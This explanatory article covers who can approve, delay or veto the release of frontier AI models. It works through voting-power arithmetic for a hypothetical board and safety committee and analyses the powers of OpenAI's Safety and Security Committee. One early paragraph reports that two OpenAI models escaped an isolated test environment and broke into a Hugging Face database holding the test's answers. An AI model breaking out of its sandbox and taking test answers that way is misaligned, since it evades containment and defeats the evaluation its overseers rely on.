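# Veto and approval powers over the release of frontier AI models

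## Who has a say in releasing a frontier model

Veto and approval powers are rights to permit, stop or shape the release of a frontier AI model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, able to write text and software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The developer's managers, its safety staff, a committee of its board, a business partner, an outside assessor or a government may have a say before a model is released. An approval regime is the set of rules that determine whose consent a release needs, in what order, on what evidence, and what happens without it. A reviewer is a person or body that judges whether the model is safe to release, though only some reviewers can stop a release.

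There is no settled definition of a frontier model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines it as a model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This threshold does not measure how dangerous a model is, and the legislators acknowledged in the act that models from smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

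### What counts as a release

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a release decision as a choice of whether to release a system, how, and under what conditions. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud, downloadable and fully open. Four broader types are enough for questions of consent: internal deployment, limited access, general access and open weights.

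Internal deployment comes first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The company's staff and automated systems use the model, often to help build the next one. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026), developers increasingly use their most capable models this way, with little outside oversight.

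A model can still harm the public before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. They broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* pointed out that ordinary users had access to neither version. Seeking consent only before the public launch would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

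The legal meaning of "deploy" therefore matters. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Internal use does not count, nor does giving an outsider the model mainly for evaluation. But the Act also has rules for internal use. Large developers must publish how they review risks before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

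Under limited access, the developer opens the model to chosen outsiders, such as a few security firms or a group of paying customers. Under general access, any customer can use it through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In both cases, the model stays on computers that the developer or its hosting partner controls. Policy researchers call this structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea, the developer can enforce rules of use, watch what users do, and withdraw access.

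A reviewer who approves the publication of a model's weights cannot reverse the release by changing her mind later, because the developer cannot recall copies that outsiders already hold. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers, and publishing them lets anyone download and run a copy of the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes this from a fully open release, in which the developer also publishes the source code, the training data and everything else. The difference matters little for approval, since the weights cannot be recalled in either case.

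In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. One model may therefore need approval several times, and a party that has a say at one stage may not have one at the next.

### The parties

Companies still write most of the rules themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. Not every approval regime includes all the parties below.

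Management usually proposes the release and often also decides on it. Under Amazon's framework, for example, senior leaders review the tests of a model's safeguards and then make the "go/no-go decision" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

An internal safety group tests the model or assesses the tests, and reports to management. At OpenAI, this group is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments.

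A board committee is made up of directors, who answer for the whole company and can in principle overrule its managers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one example.

A commercial partner is a company the developer relies on to release the model, such as a cloud provider that sells access to it. The partner can decline to offer the model to its own customers, and a contract may give it a formal say in the launch itself.

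Outside assessors examine a developer's model or safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four such assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and promised them access to unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A government may take part in a release decision through law, agreement or pressure. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the federal government to examine frontier models before public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

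Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each of these measures adds scrutiny of the model but does not necessarily give the people involved the power to delay its release.

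### Stopping, advising and shaping

Not all of this influence is a veto. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) focuses on who can stop a model's training or deployment, as opposed to who can only recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns. The table lists these powers separately, along with the rules that determine how effective they are.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
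|---|---|---|
| Veto | The power to stop a decision that would otherwise pass, without the power to choose what happens instead | The board has the votes for a launch, the safety committee refuses, and the launch is off. |
| Advice | A judgement that the decision-maker is free to ignore | The safety staff recommend against a launch, and the chief executive goes ahead. |
| Delay | The power to postpone a decision or a launch | An assessor uses a contract clause to claim ten more days of testing. |
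| Condition | A requirement that the developer must meet before consent takes effect | The committee agrees to a launch once engineers have installed a filter against questions about pathogens. |
| Agenda-setting right | The power to decide what goes to the vote, or whether and when anything does | The chief executive asks the board to vote on general access and never offers it limited access. |
| Amendment right | The power to put a changed version against the one proposed | A director moves a release without web browsing, and the board chooses between the two versions. |
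| Default outcome | What happens if nobody approves anything | The board cannot agree, and the model stays unreleased. |
| Override | The power of another party to release despite the reviewer's refusal | The committee refuses, and the chief executive uses a clause in the company's rules to launch anyway. |

Real arrangements often look stronger than they are. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the document that governs how the company handles its most dangerous capabilities, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision. The group's power is therefore advice, however expert its members and however often management follows them. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite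 Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.)

The four outside assessors are in a similar position, except that they can also publish. Apollo Research plans two reports on its work inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangement but judged it weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. A damaging report might well persuade a company to hold a model back, but the company would still decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise say that outsiders at most laboratories "cannot stop anything", though they can ask, warn or publish.

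Conditions on release are common. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after they tested the models and could not rule out that these would help novices develop biological weapons. How far a condition restrains a developer depends on who judges whether the developer has met it. Amazon's framework bars a public release without safeguards, but the senior leaders who approve the safeguards also make the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no clear mention in the framework of people assigned to challenge management, and scored Amazon at 10 per cent on that criterion.

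A reviewer with a veto can make approval conditional on a change, such as adding a filter, and block the release until the change is made. A director who can only propose amendments can put the filtered version to the board, but needs colleagues to vote for it. However, the director can get a specific alternative adopted, while the reviewer has to leave the next proposal to someone else.

The power to delay a launch can amount to a veto. If the rules set no end date, the person who holds this power can block the launch for good, and if a rival is about to launch a similar model, even a two-week delay may change what management wants to do. An override can reduce a veto to advice, particularly if whoever holds it faces no consequences for using it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each laboratory to publish a map that names who holds each power, who can override it, and which body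 must be told of the override.

Launch tends to reverse the effect of a deadlock among the people who decide on a model's release. Before launch, a deadlock keeps the model unreleased, so a reviewer who wants it held back need only withhold consent. After launch, a deadlock usually leaves it available, so the same reviewer must win support for withdrawing it. If the weights are open, even a unanimous vote to withdraw the model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

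### A board of seven

In a hypothetical company, a board of seven directors, A to G, must approve any general release of a model. The board is the approving body, meaning the board, committee or group of parties whose vote authorises a release. Its quota is the number of yes votes needed for approval, which is four, a simple majority, unless stated otherwise. A winning coalition is any set of directors whose yes votes are enough to approve a release. A, B, D and E form one, and so do A, B, C, D and E.

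Directors A, B and C also form the safety committee. Approving a release takes two of the committee's three votes, so at least two members must object to block it. The three directors vote as reviewers on the committee and also vote on the full board with D, E, F and G.

At first, the company gives the committee no separate veto, and A, B and C are simply three directors with a special interest in safety. If the board cannot approve a release without some of their votes, either because the quota is high or because the other four directors disagree, any release that passes will already have support from safety reviewers. The company then amends its rules so that a release also needs the committee's separate approval. Since the board already needed votes from some of the committee's members, it is unclear what this veto adds, even if it looks like an extra safeguard to an outsider.

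A committee's veto may add nothing to the board's vote. It is redundant if every group of directors able to approve a release already includes those whose consent the veto requires. Whether that is so at a given company depends first on how many of directors A, B and C the board needs and how many the committee needs. It also depends on preferences, since reviewers who want the same release as their colleagues have little reason to refuse it, and on evidence, since directors who have not heard of a failed test cannot weigh it in either role. The default outcome matters too, because it determines what the company gets if the committee refuses. Finally, someone has to enforce a refusal by keeping the model off the market, and Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested as "a claim, not a fact".

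## How to test whether a veto adds voting power

The safety committee's veto is redundant if even the board majority with the fewest reviewers includes enough of them to give the committee's consent, because every other majority will then have enough too.

Let the board have n members and a quota of q yes votes. Its safety committee has s members, all of them directors, and needs c yes votes to consent. That leaves n − s directors who are not reviewers. A chair who wants to approve a release with as little help from the reviewers as possible will collect those n − s votes first. If they reach q, she needs no reviewer at all. If they fall short, only reviewers can supply the remaining q − (n − s) votes. The fewest reviewers in any winning coalition is therefore

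max(0, q − (n − s)).

The committee's veto is redundant exactly when this number is at least c. Since c is at least one, the condition simplifies to

q + s − n ≥ c.

Counting no votes gives the same result. Defeating a release takes n − q + 1 no votes on the board and s − c + 1 in committee. The veto is redundant when the committee figure is at least as large as the board figure, because any group of reviewers big enough to block a release in committee could also block it on the board.

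In the hypothetical company, n is 7, s is 3 and c is 2. The table shows what happens as the quota rises.

| Board's quota | Fewest reviewers in a winning coalition | Winning coalitions without the veto | Winning coalitions with the veto | Is the veto redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 64 | 48 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 29 | 26 | No |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

With a quota of four, directors D, E, F and G can approve a release on their own, and only the committee's veto could stop them. With a quota of five, they need one reviewer. If they persuade A, the board has its five votes, and B and C can stop the launch only if the committee has a veto, which takes two refusals. The same applies if they persuade B or C instead, so the veto blocks exactly three coalitions that could otherwise approve a release. With a quota of six, any group that can approve a release includes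 at least two of the three reviewers. At most one reviewer is left to refuse, so the veto has no effect.

The company with a quota of five could truthfully tell the public that it never releases a model without a safety reviewer's support, yet it could release one that two of its three safety reviewers opposed. The committee's veto is redundant only if every winning majority includes enough reviewers to give the committee's consent, and that number depends on the committee's own voting rule. If one yes vote were enough, the veto would already be redundant at a quota of five. If consent took all three votes, so that each reviewer could block alone, the veto would be redundant only when the board had to be unanimous.

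Most boards decide by simple majority, and on those boards a committee's veto nearly always adds voting power. For example, on a board of seven with a quota of four, the veto of a committee that also decides by simple majority is redundant only if all seven directors sit on the committee.

If the committee includes outside experts, s in the formula should count only the reviewers who are also directors, because only they can be part of a board majority. A veto held by a committee made up entirely of outsiders is never redundant.

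### Quorum and absent directors

So far all seven directors have voted. In practice some miss meetings, and most boards can act without them if enough directors attend to form a quorum, the minimum for a valid decision. Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the default rules are in the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*. A majority of all directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. A board of seven can therefore meet with four directors, and the quota for approving a release is three votes when four or five attend and four votes when six or seven do.

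A company's bylaws can reduce the quorum to as little as one third of the directors, unless its certificate of incorporation (its founding document) forbids it. On a board of seven, the quorum would then be three, and if only three directors attended, two votes would pass a decision.

Absences can also make a redundant veto add power again. Suppose the bylaws require yes votes from at least 80 per cent of the directors present. With all seven present, that means six votes, and the committee's veto is redundant. If C misses the meeting, the board needs only five votes out of six, which D, E, F and G can reach with A alone. If all three reviewers are away, the other four make a quorum and can approve the release without them. An absence among the other directors doesn't have this effect. With G away, the board also needs five votes, but D, E and F can supply only three of them.

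By contrast, if a rule requires six yes votes however many directors attend, each absence makes approval harder. The political scientist George Tsebelis described this effect in the European Parliament in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). Under some procedures, the Parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members to propose amendments. He calculated that this means two thirds of those present when a quarter of the members are away, and unanimity when half are. The Parliament's leaders concentrated votes on Wednesdays so that enough members would attend. A company that relies on a high quota to protect its reviewers should therefore require a fixed number of yes votes rather than a share of those present.

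Empty seats, however, still count when calculating the quorum. In a case brought by Applied Energetics, its sole remaining director, Farley, had issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary. The board had three seats and its bylaws followed the default rule, so the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that he could not validly do either alone. If A, B and C resigned from the hypothetical board and were not replaced, D, E, F and G would still have a quorum, and three of them could approve a release. If G also resigned, the remaining three could not approve one because they would lack a quorum.

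The committee has its own quorum under the Delaware Code. By default, two of its three members must attend, and a majority of those present decides. If only two attend, both must agree, so c stays at two. But the company may lower the quorum to one third, which lets a single member consent on the committee's behalf. The bylaws may also allow the members present to appoint another director in place of an absent member, so A and B could appoint D for that meeting.

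Two other provisions of the same law affect the count. A board can act without a meeting if every director consents in writing, which makes the quota seven and any committee's veto redundant. A certificate of incorporation can give some directors more votes than others. If A, B and C had two votes each, the board would have ten votes and a majority would be six. The other four directors would need only one reviewer to reach six, so the veto would still matter.

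### How much a veto adds

The veto removes sixteen coalitions at a quota of four and three at a quota of five, so it is not redundant at either. Power indices are attempts to quantify such differences. Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed the best-known index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, as a way to work out in advance how a set of voting rules divides power among the members.

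If directors come out in favour of a release one at a time, in random order, the pivotal director is the one whose support turns a losing group into a winning one. A director's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that director is pivotal. Seven directors can be arranged in 5,040 orders. When all have equal votes and nobody has a veto, *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* defines the pivotal director as the one in the q-th place, where q is the number of votes needed for approval. Each director is equally likely to be in that place, so each has an index of 1/7.

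If one director, a lone safety reviewer, has a veto, a release needs q yes votes, including hers. If she joins before the q-th place, the group is still too small to approve the release, and someone later will be pivotal. If she joins q-th or later, the others already have at least q − 1 votes and need only hers. She is therefore pivotal in every place from the q-th to the seventh, which is 8 − q of the seven places, so her index is (8 − q)/7.

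With a quota of four, the veto raises her index from 1/7 to 4/7, a gain of 3/7. The gain falls to 2/7 at a quota of five and 1/7 at six. It is zero when the board must be unanimous, because every director can then block a release without a special veto. This matches the redundancy test, under which the veto is redundant only at a quota of seven when s and c both equal one.

The Banzhaf index, which Penrose had introduced earlier in a slightly different form, can test whether a veto adds voting power. Napel and Widgrén (2004) explain in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* that the index measures how often one member's vote decides the result, assuming each member votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of the others. Without a veto, the reviewer is decisive only when exactly q − 1 of her six colleagues vote yes, but a veto makes her decisive whenever at least q − 1 of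 them do.

| Quota | Shapley–Shubik, no veto | Shapley–Shubik, with veto | Banzhaf, no veto | Banzhaf, with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 20/64 | 42/64 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 15/64 | 22/64 |
| 6 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 6/64 | 7/64 |
| 7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/64 | 1/64 |

The gain from a veto shrinks on both measures as the quota rises, and it disappears at unanimity. At intermediate quotas, the two measures differ considerably. At a quota of six, the veto doubles the reviewer's Shapley–Shubik index but barely changes her Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index treats each of her six colleagues as equally likely to vote yes or no, so they rarely produce the five yes votes needed for her vote to affect the result.

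The same calculation works for the committee of three. Without a veto, reviewers A, B and C have a combined Shapley–Shubik index of 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If any two of them can together exercise a veto, their combined share rises to 71 per cent at a quota of four and 54 per cent at five. At a quota of six, where the test showed the veto to be redundant, their share is again 43 per cent.

A high quota also makes it harder for the board to approve a release at all. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) distinguished the members' power to start or prevent action from the power of the whole body to act, and reckoned that the original rules of the UN Security Council nearly immobilised it. The hypothetical board has 128 possible combinations of yes and no votes. With a quota of four, half of them result in approval, and the committee's veto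 cuts that to 37.5 per cent. A quota of six with no separate veto leaves about 6 per cent. A company that raises the quota until its committee's veto is redundant preserves its reviewers' ability to block a launch, but also gives that ability to every other pair of directors.

These percentages deserve some caution because the index equals a member's true chance of being pivotal only if the votes are exchangeable (Kurz and Napel, 2018, *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*). Votes are exchangeable if swapping the directors' names does not change the probability of any pattern of votes. Directors may still influence one another. The condition fails on a board where the safety reviewers are more likely than the others to vote no.

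Researchers also disagree about whether either index handles vetoes properly. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) sets out five properties that a sensible measure should have when some voters can block. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure failed four of them and the Shapley–Shubik index failed two, while the newer Recursive Measure satisfied all five. The findings of zero added power are more reliable than the other figures, because a redundant veto leaves the list of winning coalitions unchanged, and any index calculated from that list must be the same with or without the veto.

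### When directors' views are known

Real directors do not vote at random, and a director who always votes no can make the veto redundant. Suppose that G opposes every release. The votes for a release must then come from the other six directors, three of whom are reviewers. At a quota of five, D, E and F need the support of two reviewers, whereas D, E, F and G needed only one. The committee's veto, which mattered before, therefore no longer makes a difference. At a quota of four, the same happens if two of the four directors who are not reviewers always vote no. Tsebelis made this point about parliaments, where a requirement of four out of six equal parties becomes four out of five if one party votes against everything.

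Tsebelis went further and built a theory on what the parties to a decision want. He calls anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo a veto player. A veto player can be one person, like a president, or a voting body, like a parliament. Adding one makes change harder only if the newcomer would refuse something that all the existing veto players accept. A newcomer whose preferences lie within the range of theirs would never do this, and Tsebelis says the others absorb it.

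Release decisions can be placed on a scale from 0, where the model stays unreleased, to 10, where any customer can use it without restriction. Each party has a favourite point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The developer's chief executive wants 9. A cloud company whose contract gives it a veto wants 4, so it will accept anything up to 8, because 0 and 8 are equally far from 4. The two can therefore agree on any release up to 8. Suppose the developer also gives a safety reviewer a veto. If her favourite point is 6, she prefers all of those releases to no release, so her veto changes nothing. If it is 2, she will refuse anything above 4, which halves the range of possible releases.

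The rule also holds when the parties care about several things at once. Suppose a newcomer would block a change that all the existing veto players prefer to the status quo. The line halfway between the status quo and the change, at right angles to the path between them, has the existing players' favourite points on the side of the change and hers on the side of the status quo. Her favourite point therefore lies outside the area that theirs enclose, so a newcomer whose favourite point lies inside that area can never block a change they all prefer.

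This makes a reviewer harder to absorb than she would be on a single scale. She may hold a middling view on how many customers should have the model but also care about something the others ignore, such as whether outsiders have tested its safeguards. On a map with two dimensions, her favourite point then lies off the line between the chief executive's and the cloud company's, and only she would refuse some releases.

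Tsebelis applies the rule to voting bodies in three steps. First, he lists the institutions whose consent is necessary. Second, if the same members always make up the majority in one of them, he replaces the institution with those members. Third, he removes any veto player that the others absorb. In the hypothetical company, the first step lists the board and the safety committee. If A, B, D and E vote together on every release and the quota is four, the second step replaces the board with those four, because the proposal fails if any of them withdraws support. The committee needs two yes votes and already has them from A and B, so the third step removes it. If the regular majority were D, E, F and G instead, the committee would stay on the list unless its members wanted much the same as those four.

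The French president's power to veto some government decrees by refusing to sign them mattered at some times and not at others, although the constitution stayed the same. It made no difference when the president and parliament belonged to the same camp. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees, and the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which did not need his approval. Scholars disagree about whether courts work this way. According to *The German Constitutional Court as Veto Player*, by Hönnige, Engst and colleagues, scholars generally assume that constitutional courts are veto players because they can stop legislation, while Tsebelis holds that the other players always absorb them, meaning that the courts' veto adds no further constraint.

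A redundant veto adds nothing as long as the rules stay the same, whatever the directors want, while an absorbed veto can start to matter if preferences change. For example, if a bad test result moves the reviewer from 6 to 2, she can stop a launch that she would have approved the week before, without any change to the bylaws.

A member's consent can also be politically necessary even when the others have enough votes without it. Tsebelis argues that when a coalition government has more parties than it needs for a majority, the partners usually cannot ignore one that objects, even though they could outvote it. The directors of an AI company might be just as reluctant to outvote their own safety committee, in which case a formal veto would add less than the count suggests. But this protection seems weaker than having votes the others need. Tsebelis found that additional veto players reduced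 the number of significant laws more sharply in governments that needed every partner's votes than in other governments.

### The dispute over power indices

Critics see all this as reason enough to give up on indices. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) argued that indices either ignore what voters want or account for it with methods that give unstable and misleading results. They also objected that indices leave out procedure, above all who has the power to set the agenda. Defenders answered that indices suit the design of institutions for an uncertain future. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) objected to treating every possible state of the world as equally likely.

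The first objection is strong for a release decision, because the Shapley–Shubik index gives director A the same number whether A has spent a career in biosecurity or in sales. The second is even stronger, because a board may vote only on what the chief executive puts before it, and the index doesn't reflect that.

In their 2004 article, Napel and Widgrén accepted much of this, agreeing that voting weights alone can't explain particular decisions. But they rejected the critics' call to halt index-based studies. They argued that someone deciding which voting weights would be fair should ignore what the current members want, since an election or a food scare can change a government's views overnight. The same applies to someone drafting a company's bylaws without knowing who will sit on the board in five years or what the next model will be able to do.

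They also proposed a common measure for both camps, which compares the actual result with what would have happened if one member had acted differently or wanted something else. The bigger the difference, the more power that member had. The older indices are special cases in which members vote yes or no at random. The measure can also account for procedure. *Strategic Power Revisited* (Napel and Widgrén, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to five voters and needs four to accept. The proposer has more than four times as much influence on the result as any single voter.

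The measure separates power from luck, which matters when judging a safety committee by its record. Under the treaty that founded the European Economic Community, Luxembourg had too few votes ever to be decisive. It still did well because it wanted much the same things as Belgium and the Netherlands. A reviewer who has agreed with every release so far may be in Luxembourg's position, and her satisfaction with the results is weak evidence that she could have changed them.

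Braham and Holler rejected the compromise in 2005, arguing that power is a general ability and should be measured without regard to what its holder wants. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* is a reply to them. Both ability and preferences are worth examining for a veto over releases, but the redundancy test depends less on how this dispute is settled than the indices do. If a veto removes no winning coalition, no set of preferences can make it stop a release that the board has approved. If it does remove some, whether it will ever stop a release depends on who sits on the board and what they want, so the test is better at showing that a veto adds no power than at proving that it has force.

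### One director, two votes

The test assumes that a director votes the same way in both bodies. At a quota of six, every release the board approves has the support of at least two reviewers, but the committee's consent follows only if those two also vote yes in the committee.

Directors who sit on both the board and the committee may vote differently in each. The board might ask whether a launch is good for the company as a whole, while the committee asks only whether the safeguards are adequate, and a director could honestly answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The committee might meet a week later, after more tests. Or a reviewer might go along with a large majority on the board but speak more freely in a committee of three. Suppose A, B and C make up the committee, and the board approves a release by six votes to one, with only C against. If A then joins C in refusing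 consent on the committee, the release is blocked, although the committee's veto was redundant under the formula.

Once directors can split their votes in this way, the company in effect has ten votes, seven on the board and three on the committee. No board majority then guarantees the committee's consent, so the veto is not redundant at any quota.

A company can settle which case applies when it writes the rule. If a release needs six votes on the board, including at least two from members of the safety committee, each director votes once and the formula holds exactly. The requirement for two committee votes is then redundant. If the committee must meet and vote separately, its members have a second chance to refuse.

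## When the reviewers also sit on the board: OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) meets and votes separately, and it can stop a release. All its members are directors. Its powers are unusually visible from outside because two state attorneys general wrote them into agreements with the company and the committee's chair has described under oath how it uses them.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it reviews models that a separate organisation, OpenAI Group PBC, builds and releases. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has been the OpenAI Foundation and the business has been OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation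 appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

### From recommendations to a power to delay

Until September 2024, OpenAI's safety committee could only make recommendations, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. Altman left the committee that month, and Fortune (2024) reported that the committee would supervise safety evaluations of new models and could delay a launch until OpenAI had addressed its concerns. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder listed three other members: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

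The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", according to a company statement quoted in The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. It was unclear whether the committee could delay a launch even if the other directors objected, or whether it shared the decision with them. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's powers, but OpenAI has not published it.

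The committee nearly lost its role. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with charitable work and no oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, had a say because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies as "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. After the two attorneys general pressed OpenAI, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. They then set conditions for not objecting, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in a Delaware statement issued a day later.

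### What the attorneys general secured

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so it has no automatic authority over the Group, which is a separate corporation. The memorandum therefore commits the Foundation and the Group to a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must promptly give the attorney general the contract and any material amendment. The public has not seen the contract, and the memorandum does not define "effective".

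Another clause lets the committee require safeguards or halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". These thresholds are the levels of dangerous capability at which OpenAI's framework requires more protection. The committee can therefore refuse a model that passes every test in the framework, without showing that anyone broke a rule. Delaware secured the same power for the committee.

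The approval right and the power to halt have different default outcomes. A tied vote or a failure to meet keeps the model unreleased if the launch needs the committee's approval, whereas a tie lets the launch go ahead if the committee has to order a halt. The SSC had four members when OpenAI signed the memorandum, so a two–two split was quite possible. The unpublished contract may settle which default applies.

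On safety and security matters, the committee's members and the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. On other matters, the mission no longer takes priority over profit, as the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out. The statement is by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring.

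This duty bars directors from approving a launch for one kind of reason, but it does not require them to be cautious. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A director who agrees with them could approve a risky launch purely to serve the mission.

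The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on the Group's. He can attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees as a non-voting observer, and he receives all the information the Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety.

The Foundation must also notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, but this requirement does not let him veto the change. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice for a change to the Group's mission or control, but sets no minimum notice period for a change to the committee's authority. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

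Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter said the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. The main change is that OpenAI now owes these commitments to public officials who can take it to court.

### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, joined both boards in July 2026.

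Paul Christiano followed in September, joining the Foundation's board and the SSC but serving only as a non-voting observer at the Group, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He still held his government job when the Foundation announced his appointment, and in that job he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

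| Number of members | October 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's board | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Group's board | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| SSC | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| SSC members on the Group's board | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Directors outside the SSC | 4 | 6 | 6 |

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, also puts the Foundation's board at eleven members. The committee has five members if its four earlier members have all stayed, but the announcement of Christiano's appointment names only him and Kolter.

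D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are the three committee members on the Group's board. The other six directors, who all sit on both boards, are Altman, Vélez, Vince, Bret Taylor (who chairs both), Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Adebayo Ogunlesi.

### Counting the votes

OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rule or said whether either board votes on individual launches, but the redundancy test, q + s − n ≥ c, still applies to each possibility. Both boards have six directors who are not reviewers, so n − s is six. The veto is therefore redundant only if the board's quota is at least six more than the number of yes votes the committee needs.

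| Yes votes the SSC needs | Group's board of nine: veto redundant at a quota of | Foundation's board of eleven: veto redundant at a quota of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 or more | 7 or more |
| 2 (a majority if three members attend) | 8 or 9 | 8 or more |
| 3 (a majority of all five) | 9 | 9 or more |
| 4 | Never | 10 or 11 |
| 5 (any member can block) | Never | 11 |

If the boards decide by simple majority, a release needs five votes at the Group and six at the Foundation. The six directors outside the committee could provide enough votes on either board without any reviewer's support, so the veto adds voting power under every rule in the table. On the Foundation's board, 1,024 combinations of directors could approve a release by simple majority. If the SSC also decides by majority, its veto blocks 256 of them.

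The Group's managers may well launch models without a board vote. In that case, no reviewer takes part in the launch decision, so it cannot imply the committee's consent. The veto would be redundant only if OpenAI's boards had to decide almost unanimously, and nothing in the published documents suggests that they do. Even then, the veto could matter if reviewers voted differently on the committee than on the board.

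Before July 2026, the Foundation's board had eight directors, only four of whom were outside the committee. A majority required five directors, so it always included at least one reviewer. After Vélez and Vince joined, the directors outside the committee had a majority of their own.

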